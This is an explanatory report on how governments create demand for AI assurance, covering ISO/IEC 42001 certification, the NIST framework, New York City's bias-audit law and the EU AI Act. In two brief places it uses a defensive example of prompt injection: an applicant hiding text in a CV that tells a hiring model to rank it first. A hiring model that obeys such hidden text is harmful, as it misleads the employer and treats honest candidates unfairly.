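# Government Demand for AI Safety Standards and Certification, and the Market It Creates

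## Standards, certificates and what counts as the market

AI assurance means measuring and evaluating whether an AI system, or the organisation that develops it, meets stated criteria, and communicating the result to people who have to rely on it. The word "assurance" comes from accountancy, and the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) notes that it later spread to cyber security and quality management. Since about 2019, governments have gone from publishing voluntary principles for AI to backing technical standards and registering auditors, and some now require companies to pay for an outside audit.

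Such measures give companies reasons to spend money, and auditors, certifiers and software vendors compete for it. It is hard to establish how much of the spending comes from regulation, partly because published estimates cover different activities under the same name. Distinguishing these activities requires some terms, nearly all of which are older than the AI industry.

### The assurance chain

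In a hypothetical case, a software company called Tamar sells a system that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. A supermarket chain wants to buy it but suspects the ranking may disadvantage some groups of applicants, and nobody on its staff can check.

Somebody must first settle what "disadvantage" means and how to measure it. This is done in a technical standard, a document in which experts and interested parties agree on terms, methods or requirements. Without standards, according to the UK guidance, "we have advice, not assurance". Tamar's system would need several. The guidance uses the example of a bias audit, which needs one standard for vocabulary, others for the company's internal procedures and for methods of measurement, and another for acceptable results. Setting the acceptable result is awkward, because a measurement standard can specify how to compare the rates at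 which men and women reach the interview stage, but someone still has to decide how large a gap is too large.

An assessor then compares the system with the criteria. This step is called conformity assessment, and ISO's *Conformity assessment* distinguishes several activities within it. Testing determines a characteristic of a product, usually in a laboratory. Inspection is a regular check against set criteria. Certification is a written assurance from an independent body that something meets specific requirements. Tamar could run the tests itself, but the supermarket would have reason to discount the result. A third-party audit is an assessment by an organisation independent of both.

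The UK guidance describes a hiring case much like Tamar's. The auditor agrees the scope with the company, obtains data and access to the system, and measures the outcomes of the sifting algorithm. The auditor finds that the algorithm passes candidates from one area more often than those from others, which matters because a home address can correlate with ethnicity, age or disability. The auditor then recommends changes and helps the developers make them. A certificate would go further than this audit, because the certifier formally states that the requirements have been met.

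The supermarket now has to worry about whether the assessor is any good. Accreditation addresses this by having an authoritative body formally recognise that a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial. The British government has appointed one such body, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). ANSI's *ISO management system vs conformity assessment standards* describes the standards for accreditors and certifiers, the 17000 series, which set requirements for competence, impartiality and consistent operation. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, writes standards but issues no certificates, so a company that advertises itself as "certified by ISO" is mistaken or dishonest. ISO does not treat accreditation as compulsory, and an unaccredited certifier may be reputable, but the buyer has less evidence of it.

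The accreditor also cannot cover much of the trade. According to the UK guidance, UKAS cannot accredit firms that sell "assurance as a service", because doing so would create a conflict of interest. A consultancy that helps Tamar improve its governance may do useful, well-paid work, but its advice is not accredited.

The last party in the chain is whoever relies on the evidence, which may be a regulator deciding whether Tamar has complied with a law or the supermarket deciding whether to sign. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the trade association techUK, adds investors who ask for assurance evidence before putting money in and insurers who weigh it when deciding on cover.

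The UK government's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) found that in other industries, certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature, after principles, standards and methods of assessment. AI has followed that order so far. The main certifiable AI standard dates from December 2023, and the standard for the bodies that certify against it came out only in July 2025.

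### Certifying the organisation and testing the model

ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable standard, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation governs its use of AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains that the organisation must assess its risks and, where an AI system could seriously affect people, assess that impact too. It then runs a cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting. Certification is voluntary. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) sets extra requirements for certifiers, which accreditation bodies can use to assess them.

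If Tamar earns the certificate, an outside auditor has confirmed that someone at the company is responsible for AI risk, that the company keeps a record of risks and that managers review it. The audit does not involve running the ranking model on applications to see whom it rejects. Tamar could follow every procedure and still sell a model that marks down people who took time off to raise children. Its staff might have missed the problem, or recorded it and judged it tolerable. The standard allows that judgement. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that the definition of high or unacceptable risk has to come from context, contract or law.

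*CEDAR-42001* (2026), which concerns AI in physical machinery such as robotaxis, states that ISO/IEC 42001 does not certify the safety or security of a deployed system. The scope of a certificate can also be narrow. The AIQI Consortium, an international group working on AI standards and certification, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* that the certified "organisation" may be a single department of a larger one, and that a new company might qualify before it is fully in business if its procedures exist and it can show evidence of them.

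Older management standards have the same limit, as acknowledged by ISO and the IAF, the former international forum of accreditation bodies. Their *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000*, on food safety, warns that a certified producer may still have to recall products and that the certificate does not cover the products themselves. Their *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001* has a similar warning about quality management. Process certification is still worth having because it gives some confidence that an organisation will notice and correct its failures, but it is not evidence that a given product has no faults.

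Testing the model examines the product directly. The British Standards Institution sells a service that examines a client's algorithms, models and datasets. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts ISO/IEC 42001 with an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, in which assessors go through one AI application step by step and gather evidence on fairness, reliability, transparency and three other dimensions. This is much closer to what the supermarket wanted to know.

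But test results can quickly go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model and the software around it and as users change their behaviour. The paper is about the most capable general-purpose AI, but the point about retraining applies equally to a hiring tool. If Tamar retrains its model in March, a February test no longer describes the product it sells. *Frontier AI Auditing* also regards testing models in isolation as insufficient, because harm can arise from weak security or from poor decisions inside the company. A careful buyer would therefore want evidence about both the model and the company that builds it, but *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) finds that few evaluation resources cover both the process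 of building a system and the outcomes it produces.

The distinction matters commercially because one management certificate can cover a company's whole range of AI products for three years, while a rule requiring a new test of every significant model update would bring testers repeat business.

### Five ways a government creates demand

The most direct way for a government to create demand is to make audits compulsory. If a law bars employers from using a hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it recently, every employer the law covers becomes a customer for audits. New York City's bias audit law for hiring tools is the standard example.

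A government can also make conformity assessment a condition of market access, so that Tamar may not sell its product until someone has shown that it meets the legal requirements. The EU's AI Act does this for high-risk systems. The amount of work for outside assessors depends on who is allowed to carry out the assessment. If the law lets Tamar assess its own product, its costs still rise, but outside assessors may earn nothing.

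Public bodies are large buyers and can require assurance in their contracts. This has worked for older standards. IAF and ISO observe that organisations use ISO 9001 certification to win the right to tender. Martin Cooper, writing for BCS, the British professional body for computing, expects private buyers to follow public ones. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), set out a plan to build a tool called AI Management Essentials into government procurement. But that tool is a self-assessment that suppliers can complete for free.

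The fourth method is to give certified companies a legal benefit. A statute might give a company with a valid certificate a defence in court, or a presumption that it has complied with the law. EU product law contains such a presumption for products that follow certain European standards. Brundage and colleagues think audits could help companies even without such a statute, because the standard of care for deploying advanced AI is unsettled and an independent assessment would let a company show in advance that it had acted reasonably. Companies don't have to seek these benefits, so demand for certification depends on how valuable their lawyers think the protection is.

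Finally, governments pay suppliers. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, and an earlier competition gave just over £500,000 to four teams working on bias audits. Strictly speaking, these grants support supply rather than demand, because they may lead to better or cheaper audits but give the supermarket no new reason to buy one.

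Statutory demand is spending required by a law that is in force or has been enacted with a start date. An audit duty in a draft bill creates no statutory demand, though it may persuade cautious companies to prepare. A duty that the legislature has postponed creates none until the new date. Some demand has little to do with any government. DSIT's research suggested that most British buyers of assurance were mainly protecting their reputations.

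### Four markets under one name

When the supermarket adopts Tamar's system, it may buy assurance services by hiring an auditor, a testing laboratory or a certifier, and perhaps a consultancy to prepare for them. It may also subscribe to an AI governance platform, which is software that keeps an inventory of an organisation's AI systems, applies the organisation's policies to them and stores evidence of compliance. A platform can make an audit easier but cannot replace one.

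A company that uses AI may also buy security tools, which protect its systems against attack. For instance, a job applicant could hide text in a CV that instructs a hiring model to rank it first, and a security tool would try to detect that text. Companies would want this protection even without regulation, so a forecast that counts security tools as "AI governance" will tend to overstate the demand that regulation creates.

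The remaining cost is internal compliance work, the hours that lawyers, engineers and managers spend on documentation, risk assessments and meetings. It can be a company's largest compliance expense without bringing revenue to any supplier. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for AI governance*, a study for the British government, therefore models the cost of compliance separately from the size of the market.

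DSIT's count of British AI assurance suppliers includes specialist auditors, some companies that adopt AI in-house, and AI developers, which form the largest group. Including developers is defensible because they build and sell testing tools, but the "assurance market" in that study is much wider than the market for independent audits.

### Revenue, spending and value added

Estimates also differ in whether they measure spending, revenue or gross value added (GVA), all of which are correct measures of the market's size. Suppose the supermarket pays an audit firm £20,000. The audit firm pays a testing laboratory £5,000, the laboratory spends £1,000 of that on cloud computing, and neither buys anything else. The supermarket's spending is £20,000, but the two assurance businesses have combined revenue of £25,000 because the laboratory's fee is counted twice. Their GVA, the value of output minus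 the goods and services bought in, is £15,000 for the audit firm and £4,000 for the laboratory, or £19,000 in total.

The gap between revenue and gross value added (GVA) can be much wider in real industries. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* puts the whole British AI sector's revenue at £23.9 billion and its GVA at £11.8 billion, about half as much. No fixed ratio converts one into the other. An earlier edition, *Artificial intelligence sector study*, found that large AI companies generated 60p of GVA for each pound of revenue, and smaller ones much less. Geography also complicates the figures, because a British auditor's revenue includes work for foreign clients, while British buyers spend some of their money abroad.

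### Building an estimate from the bottom up

For a market that rests on legal duties, the natural method is to count the duties:

annual market = organisations covered × share that must buy × purchases per year × price

In a hypothetical country, 10,000 employers use automated hiring tools. A new law requires the largest 40 per cent to buy an independent audit every year, and each audit costs £15,000. The annual market is 10,000 × 0.4 × 1 × £15,000, or £60 million. These numbers are invented, as are the variations below, which show how much the total changes when the legislature amends a clause.

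| Invented rule | Organisations covered | Share that must buy | Purchases per year | Price | Annual market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger employers need a yearly audit | 10,000 | 40% | 1 | £15,000 | £60 million |
| The audit is due every second year | 10,000 | 40% | 0.5 | £15,000 | £30 million |
| Most employers may assess themselves | 10,000 | 5% | 1 | £15,000 | £7.5 million |
| The duty falls on software vendors instead | 50 | 100% | 1 | £60,000 | £3 million |
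| The legislature postpones the duty | 10,000 | 0% | 1 | £15,000 | £0 |

Moving the duty from employers to vendors cuts the market by 95 per cent, even if each audit costs four times as much, because one audit of Tamar's product now covers all of Tamar's customers. The formula also assumes full compliance, so if half the employers ignore the law, half the revenue disappears. It measures the total that companies must spend, which is more than the law has added if some of them were already buying audits.

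Most published forecasts work from the top down, applying a chosen growth rate to an estimate of the present market. DSIT's figure of £6.53 billion for the British market by 2035 assumes that growth continues at roughly the rate of the previous five years. This method is quick and includes voluntary purchases, which a count of legal duties leaves out. But the result is sensitive to the growth rate. A hypothetical market of £100 million reaches about £305 million after five years at 25 per cent a year, and about £448 million at 35 per cent. The calculation also doesn't include legal requirements, so if a parliament delays an audit requirement, the forecast stays the same unless the forecaster changes the rate.

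## Voluntary frameworks and the first compulsory audit law, 2019–2023

Governments imposed almost no AI audit requirements in 2019 because they were still agreeing on principles. In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted a Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence. Its five principles are that AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent, and be robust and safe, and that the people who build and run it should be accountable. The Recommendation has no legal force, so a company could endorse every principle without changing a product or hiring an auditor.

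Principles this broad also give engineers little guidance, so governments began to offer voluntary tools and frameworks. Singapore launched a testing toolkit, AI Verify, in 2022. The US Congress had already directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to write a framework for managing AI risk.

### The NIST framework

NIST published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023. The framework adapts its definition of an AI system partly from the OECD's Recommendation, but also lists outcomes that an organisation can check. On accountability, for example, an organisation should document who is responsible for which risks, train its staff, and have its executives take responsibility for decisions to develop or deploy AI.

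The framework sorts its outcomes into four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Suppose the supermarket chain from the previous section adopts it before buying Tamar's hiring software. Under Govern, which applies throughout, the supermarket sets its policies, lists the AI systems it uses and names the people responsible for them. Under Map, it writes down what the hiring tool is for, whom it could affect and which parts come from outside suppliers, then makes a first decision on whether to go ahead. Under Measure, it tests the tool before it goes live and regularly afterwards. Under Manage, it ranks the risks it found and acts on them, perhaps by restricting the tool or dropping it.

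These functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories, according to *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an online summary. NIST does not intend them as a checklist, and users may choose the ones that suit them. Each organisation also decides how much risk it will tolerate, so two supermarkets could both follow the framework and reach opposite decisions about the same tool. The framework has no certification, unlike ISO/IEC 42001.

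Even so, the framework can create work for suppliers. It calls for policies on the risks of third-party software and data, documented controls on third-party components, and contingency plans in case a high-risk third-party system fails. The supermarket cannot do much of this without information from Tamar, and NIST warns that a developer may not be open about how it measured risk. A careful buyer would therefore write its questions into the contract. Answering them would become a condition of sale for Tamar, even though the framework is voluntary for the supermarket, and Tamar might then pay for testing or governance software to produce the answers.

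How often this happens is hard to establish. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, a glossary entry written for procurement staff, states that federal agencies and most US-based enterprises treat the framework as their default reference. This claim is plausible but weak evidence of spending.

Legislators can also refer to the framework in statutes. A 2025 Texas law protects a company from liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's companion document on generative AI or another recognised framework. Neither this defence nor contracts that refer to the framework create statutory demand.

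### New York City makes audits compulsory

New York City's council passed a law on hiring software in November 2021. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, the city became the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. They may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and they have published a summary of the results. At least ten business days before using it, they must also notify candidates who live in the city. The duty falls on the employer, although most employers lease these tools from a vendor.

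A tool counts if it uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and the employer uses that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". In its final rule of April 2023, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, narrowed this phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means. The supermarket therefore needs an audit if it gives Tamar's score 40 per cent of the weight and two other criteria 30 per cent each, but not if it weights all three equally.

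The rule disqualifies an auditor who has helped use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor may not have an employment relationship with the employer or the vendor, or a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The employer may still choose the auditor and pay the fee.

According to DCWP, the law took effect on 1 January 2023, but enforcement began on 5 July. The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

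### Calculating an impact ratio

The core of the audit is a simple calculation called the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor finds each group's selection rate by dividing the number selected by the number who applied, then divides that rate by the highest group's rate. The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, and reports how many people were left out because their sex or race was unknown.

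These rows come from a worked example in the City of New York's rule. The last three rows cover people who are not Hispanic or Latino.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

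The rates by sex are almost equal, with a ratio of 0.98 (47.0 divided by 48.0). In the combined categories, white men have the highest rate, at 52.2, and Native American women have a rate of 41.2, which gives them a ratio of 0.79. That is just under 0.8, the threshold in the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb US regulators use to spot possible discrimination.

The impact ratio of 0.79 for these 17 women is the only one below 0.8 in the example, and the auditor could leave it out. The rule allows auditors to exclude any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, and these women make up 0.7 per cent. This exclusion has a sound statistical basis, since selecting one more of them would have raised the ratio to 0.90. But the smallest minorities may get no impact ratio as a result. The auditor must justify the exclusion and still report the group's numbers and selection rate.

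If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss large disparities among the top scorers. If 500 men and 500 women apply and 250 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 50, and 40 of those are men, men have an 8 per cent chance of an interview and women 2 per cent, a ratio of 0.25.

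Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. A second example in the city's rule contains a ratio of 0.33, and the law would let an employer with that result publish it and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, so the published figure could help someone suing the employer.

Two features of the audit limit what auditors can earn from it. Several employers may rely on one audit of a vendor's tool if each has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The required calculation is also easy to automate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit firm, Eticas, built for this purpose. A more thorough audit would cost more, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to gain access to the algorithm,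 what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A buyer who only wants to comply therefore has little reason to pay for a more thorough audit.

### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, researchers trained 155 students at Cornell University to search for audits as a job seeker would. The researchers started with employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, added leading internship providers and employers identified in a pilot search for audits, and removed companies far from New York. They drew 391 employers at random from the remaining 511. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask what they had missed, which turned up two more audits.

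The study found 18 employers with audit reports and 13 with notices to candidates, but only 11 with both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5 per cent) had published an audit.

The 95 per cent of employers with no audit on their websites were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use a covered tool, and an outsider cannot tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". The sample also leans towards professional jobs, and because it included employers from the pilot search, the 5 per cent may be too high for New York employers in general. However, the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not have seen notices that employers sent only to applicants.

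The published audits looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. This suggests that employers publish favorable results and withhold the others, though the researchers could not prove it. Because some audits go unposted, a count of published audits understates the number sold. Duplicates inflate the count, since the 18 employers posted only 13 different reports.

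A longer search found more audits. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) looked for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the US by revenue, had a published audit. The city appeared to keep no public register, so the team spent hundreds of hours searching and may still have missed some. If each report had cost $20,000, an invented price, the 44 would have brought auditors $880,000 over 16 months.

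### What the city enforced

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, calling it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline posing as complainants, and three-quarters of the calls went to the wrong place. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post from an IT supplier, reports two real complaints in two years.

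The Comptroller's staff also rechecked 32 companies that DCWP had reviewed. The department had found only one problem, but the state auditors found 17 potential violations, involving issues such as audit quality, auditor independence and public posting. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, and so had at least tried to comply. The recheck therefore could not show how many employers that had published nothing were breaking the law. In a newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller acknowledges that DCWP had particular trouble where employers had disclosed nothing.

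*Null Compliance* says enforcement depends on complaints because the law gives DCWP no proactive powers of investigation, but the Comptroller concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement. The statute favours the Comptroller's reading because it lets the city's lawyers bring proceedings and does not require a complaint first, although it does not explicitly grant power to inspect an employer's software. DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to create a process for finding violations without a complaint.

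### Three explanations and three forecasts

Suppose a forecaster counts 1,000 New York employers with hiring software, assumes each will buy a $20,000 audit every year, and predicts an annual market of $20 million. Only 100 employers buy audits, so the market is $2 million. What the forecaster should do next depends on why the other 900 didn't buy one.

These employers may not use tools the law covers. In that case the forecaster counted the wrong employers, and even perfect enforcement would leave the market at $2 million. No reliable figure exists for how many employers use tools that meet the city's definition. Gerchick and colleagues cite an industry report that more than 98 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but such software can fall outside the definition if it doesn't score applicants or if the employer doesn't give the score the most weight. The share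 of employers using covered tools could therefore be far below 98 per cent.

Alternatively, the 900 may have decided that the law does not apply to them. Of the 26 employers that answered the *Null Compliance* researchers, 23 said they were not covered, and one employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool fell outside the law. Some companies said on their websites that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which is not enough to exempt them. However, only 26 of 391 employers chose to reply, and most of the 23 may have been right. If this explanation is correct, the potential market is between $2 million and $20 million, depending on how many of these decisions would survive a challenge. A clearer definition of what the law covers might increase demand for audits more than a larger enforcement budget would.

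Finally, the 900 may be breaking the law because they expect no penalty. The full $20 million could then be reached without new legislation. The Comptroller's findings and employers' incentives both support this explanation. An employer with a poor result risks a discrimination suit if it publishes, but a fine of at most $1,500 a day if it does not. However, the students searched less than four months after enforcement began, when employers had had little time to learn how weak it would be. Weak enforcement better explains why published audits were still scarce more than a year later.

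The evidence does not cleanly separate the first two explanations, because both depend on the same narrow definition. Together they probably account for more of the initial shortage than weak enforcement does. Enforcement could also reduce the number of buyers. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using its tools for New York jobs to comply, and others could give the score less weight. A forecast of full compliance therefore has to allow for employers who comply by leaving the market.

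Enforcement by DCWP may provide a better test of whether noncompliance or the law's definition is limiting audit sales. The AI strategy of its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026). WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that the department has more money and staff, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. If DCWP pursues employers that have published nothing and audit sales then jump, many of those employers probably already owed an audit. If sales barely move, the definition is more likely the constraint.

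## The EU AI Act makes conformity assessment a condition of sale, 2021–2024

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed a law on AI for the whole EU economy. It had considered a voluntary label for trustworthy AI and compulsory rules for every AI system. In its *Impact Assessment* (2021), the Commission argued that users trust legal requirements more than voluntary commitments, but that rules for every system would impose disproportionate costs on companies. It therefore proposed compulsory requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. After three years of negotiation, the European Parliament and the member states adopted the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or Regulation 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024.

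The Act follows the model the EU already uses for toys, lifts and medical devices. Legislators write general requirements, standards bodies work out the technical detail, and the manufacturer must show that its product conforms before selling it. The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the product and can sell it in every member state. This procedure applies only to high-risk systems. The Act also bans some uses of AI and has separate rules for general-purpose models.

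Some systems are high-risk because of the product they belong to, such as an AI safety component in a medical device or lift that EU law already requires a third party to assess. Others are high-risk because of their purpose. Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Tamar's hiring software falls under employment.

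### From design to CE mark

Suppose Tamar wants to sell its software to a supermarket chain in Ireland. Tamar is the "provider", because it developed the system and sells it under its own name, and the supermarket is the "deployer". Deployers have some duties, such as assigning people to oversee the system, but the provider does most of the work, whereas in New York the employer does.

Tamar would first check whether the system qualifies for an exemption. An Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A provider that claims this exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. But an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, and scoring applicants on their work history almost certainly counts as profiling.

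Tamar must therefore meet Articles 9 to 15.

| Article | Subject | What Tamar would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Identify foreseeable harms, such as marking down people with career breaks, and reduce them throughout the system's life |
| 10 | Data | Use relevant and representative data, and check it for bias |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Write down how the system works and how it meets the requirements |
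| 12 | Record-keeping | Build in automatic logs |
| 13 | Information | Give the supermarket instructions that explain the system's accuracy and limits |
| 14 | Human oversight | Let a recruiter understand, override or stop the system |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Test the system and protect it against attacks, such as hidden instructions in a CV |

These articles contain almost no numbers. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Article 10 requires data that is "sufficiently representative". Unlike New York's law, the Act requires an acceptable result, but Tamar has to work out how to measure it.

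Article 17 also requires a quality management system, which consists of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product, for managing data, and for reporting incidents. It resembles the management system in ISO/IEC 42001, but the Act makes it a legal duty.

Tamar then compiles the technical documentation, covering the system's design, training data, test results and oversight measures, and completes the conformity assessment. It signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark (digitally, if it sells the software online) and registers itself and the system in an EU database. After the sale it must monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the documentation for ten years.

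If Tamar makes a "substantial modification", it has to repeat the assessment. But for systems that keep learning after sale, the Act exempts changes that the provider planned in advance and described in the original documentation. This limits the repeat business that assessors could get from frequent model updates.

Breaking these rules can cost a large company €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies.

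### How standards create a presumption

The requirements are so general that they leave much of the detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, a provider that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat its system as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. If a harmonised standard set out how to test whether training data represents the people who apply for jobs, Tamar could follow it instead of inventing a method and defending it to a regulator.

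Providers may prove compliance without following the standards. If no suitable standards exist, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications", which have the same legal effect.

The presumption of conformity comes from following the standard, so Tamar does not need a certificate to benefit from it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not provide it, because only standards cited in the Official Journal carry the presumption. The harmonised standards were so late that the EU postponed the high-risk duties. For biometric systems, the lack of a standard also changes who must do the assessment.

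### Who carries out the assessment

The EU AI Act's *Article 43* sets out which systems need an outside assessor.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, where the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider chooses between assessing the system itself and using a notified body |
| Biometrics, where standards and specifications do not exist or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body |
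| The other seven areas in Annex III | The provider |
| AI in medical devices, toys, lifts and other products covered by the EU laws in Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product's own law requires, with the AI requirements added |

A provider that assesses its own system follows the internal control procedure in Annex VI. Tamar would verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and examine its technical documentation to decide whether the software meets the requirements. It would also check that its design process and monitoring match the documentation. Nobody outside the company takes part, although a regulator can demand the documentation later.

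A notified body is an organisation, often a private testing company, that a member state has designated to carry out third-party assessments. Under Annex VII it assesses the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation for each system. It can inspect the training data, ask for more tests or run its own, and examine the model itself if all other checks are not enough. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which lasts up to four years for an Annex III system, and audits the provider periodically afterwards. A provider that needs this certificate cannot legally sell the system without it.

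Biometric systems include remote face recognition and emotion recognition. If a standard exists but the Commission has cited it with a restriction, the notified body assesses only the restricted part. Providers can normally choose any notified body, but a public market surveillance authority instead assesses systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions. This prevents private certifiers from assessing systems for what may be some of the largest buyers of face recognition.

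For regulated products such as scanners, the notified body that already examines the device would also examine the AI that reads its scans. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid third-party assessment by following harmonised standards. The manufacturer keeps this option only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, clarifies that an AI safety component does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to choose a third-party procedure. It also makes the quality management system part of the assessment for these products, which may add to notified bodies' work. For cars, aircraft and, since the amendment, machinery, the AI requirements instead apply to manufacturers through the sector's own rules.

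### What is left for certifiers

Most stand-alone high-risk systems therefore need no outside certifier. The 2026 amendment lists codes for the kinds of system that a notified body is competent to assess, and the only Annex III systems on the list are biometric. The Commission can extend third-party assessment to the other seven areas without a new act of Parliament, but until it does, Tamar does not have to hire a certifier.

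Requiring certificates for everything would have been difficult in any case. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo et al., 2021), a report for the Commission by the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone, found that qualified notified bodies were in extremely short supply. Experts consulted for the study said that notified bodies for medical devices seldom if ever examined software as a product, partly because nobody can test software exhaustively and partly because a notified body could face legal claims if it missed a defect.

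Much of the compulsory work will probably go to established notified bodies. An AI component makes a regulated product high-risk only if that product already needs third-party assessment, so most of these manufacturers already have an assessor that can charge them for the extra hours. The Act doesn't require anyone to hire a new firm that specialises in auditing hiring software, though such a firm might still sell Tamar a voluntary audit to reassure the supermarket. Consultants and vendors of governance software can also sell help with the self-assessment.

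### The cost of one system

Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of compliance for an imaginary "AI unit", a system that costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks each requirement would involve, took the time for each task from standard tables that the German government uses, and priced that time at €32 an hour, the EU average for the information and communication sector. They then added the cost of outside purchases and extra staff. Experts at the study's workshop objected that AI specialists cost more than €32 an hour.

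The study predates the Act's final text and uses five requirements from a 2020 Commission white paper. The Commission took its figures from the study but counted only some of them as costs to the provider.

| Requirement | Study's estimate | Commission's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Counted |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 | Counted |
| Provision of information | €3,627 | Counted |
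| Human oversight | €7,764 | Left out, as a cost to the user |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Left out, as normal business practice |
| Total | €29,277 | About €10,800 |

The study's total is 17 per cent of the cost of developing the system. The total is for a company that starts with nothing in place, so the researchers deducted work that companies would do anyway. By 2025 this reduced the total by 36 per cent, to €18,629. The Commission made a similar deduction from its smaller total and arrived at €6,000 to €7,000.

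The Commission was right that human oversight mostly costs the supermarket rather than Tamar. Its treatment of robustness is less convincing. It removed the whole item because a company that sells working software has to test it anyway, and then discounted the remaining items for existing good practice. The study had calculated that discount across all five requirements, so the Commission probably counted some of the same savings twice.

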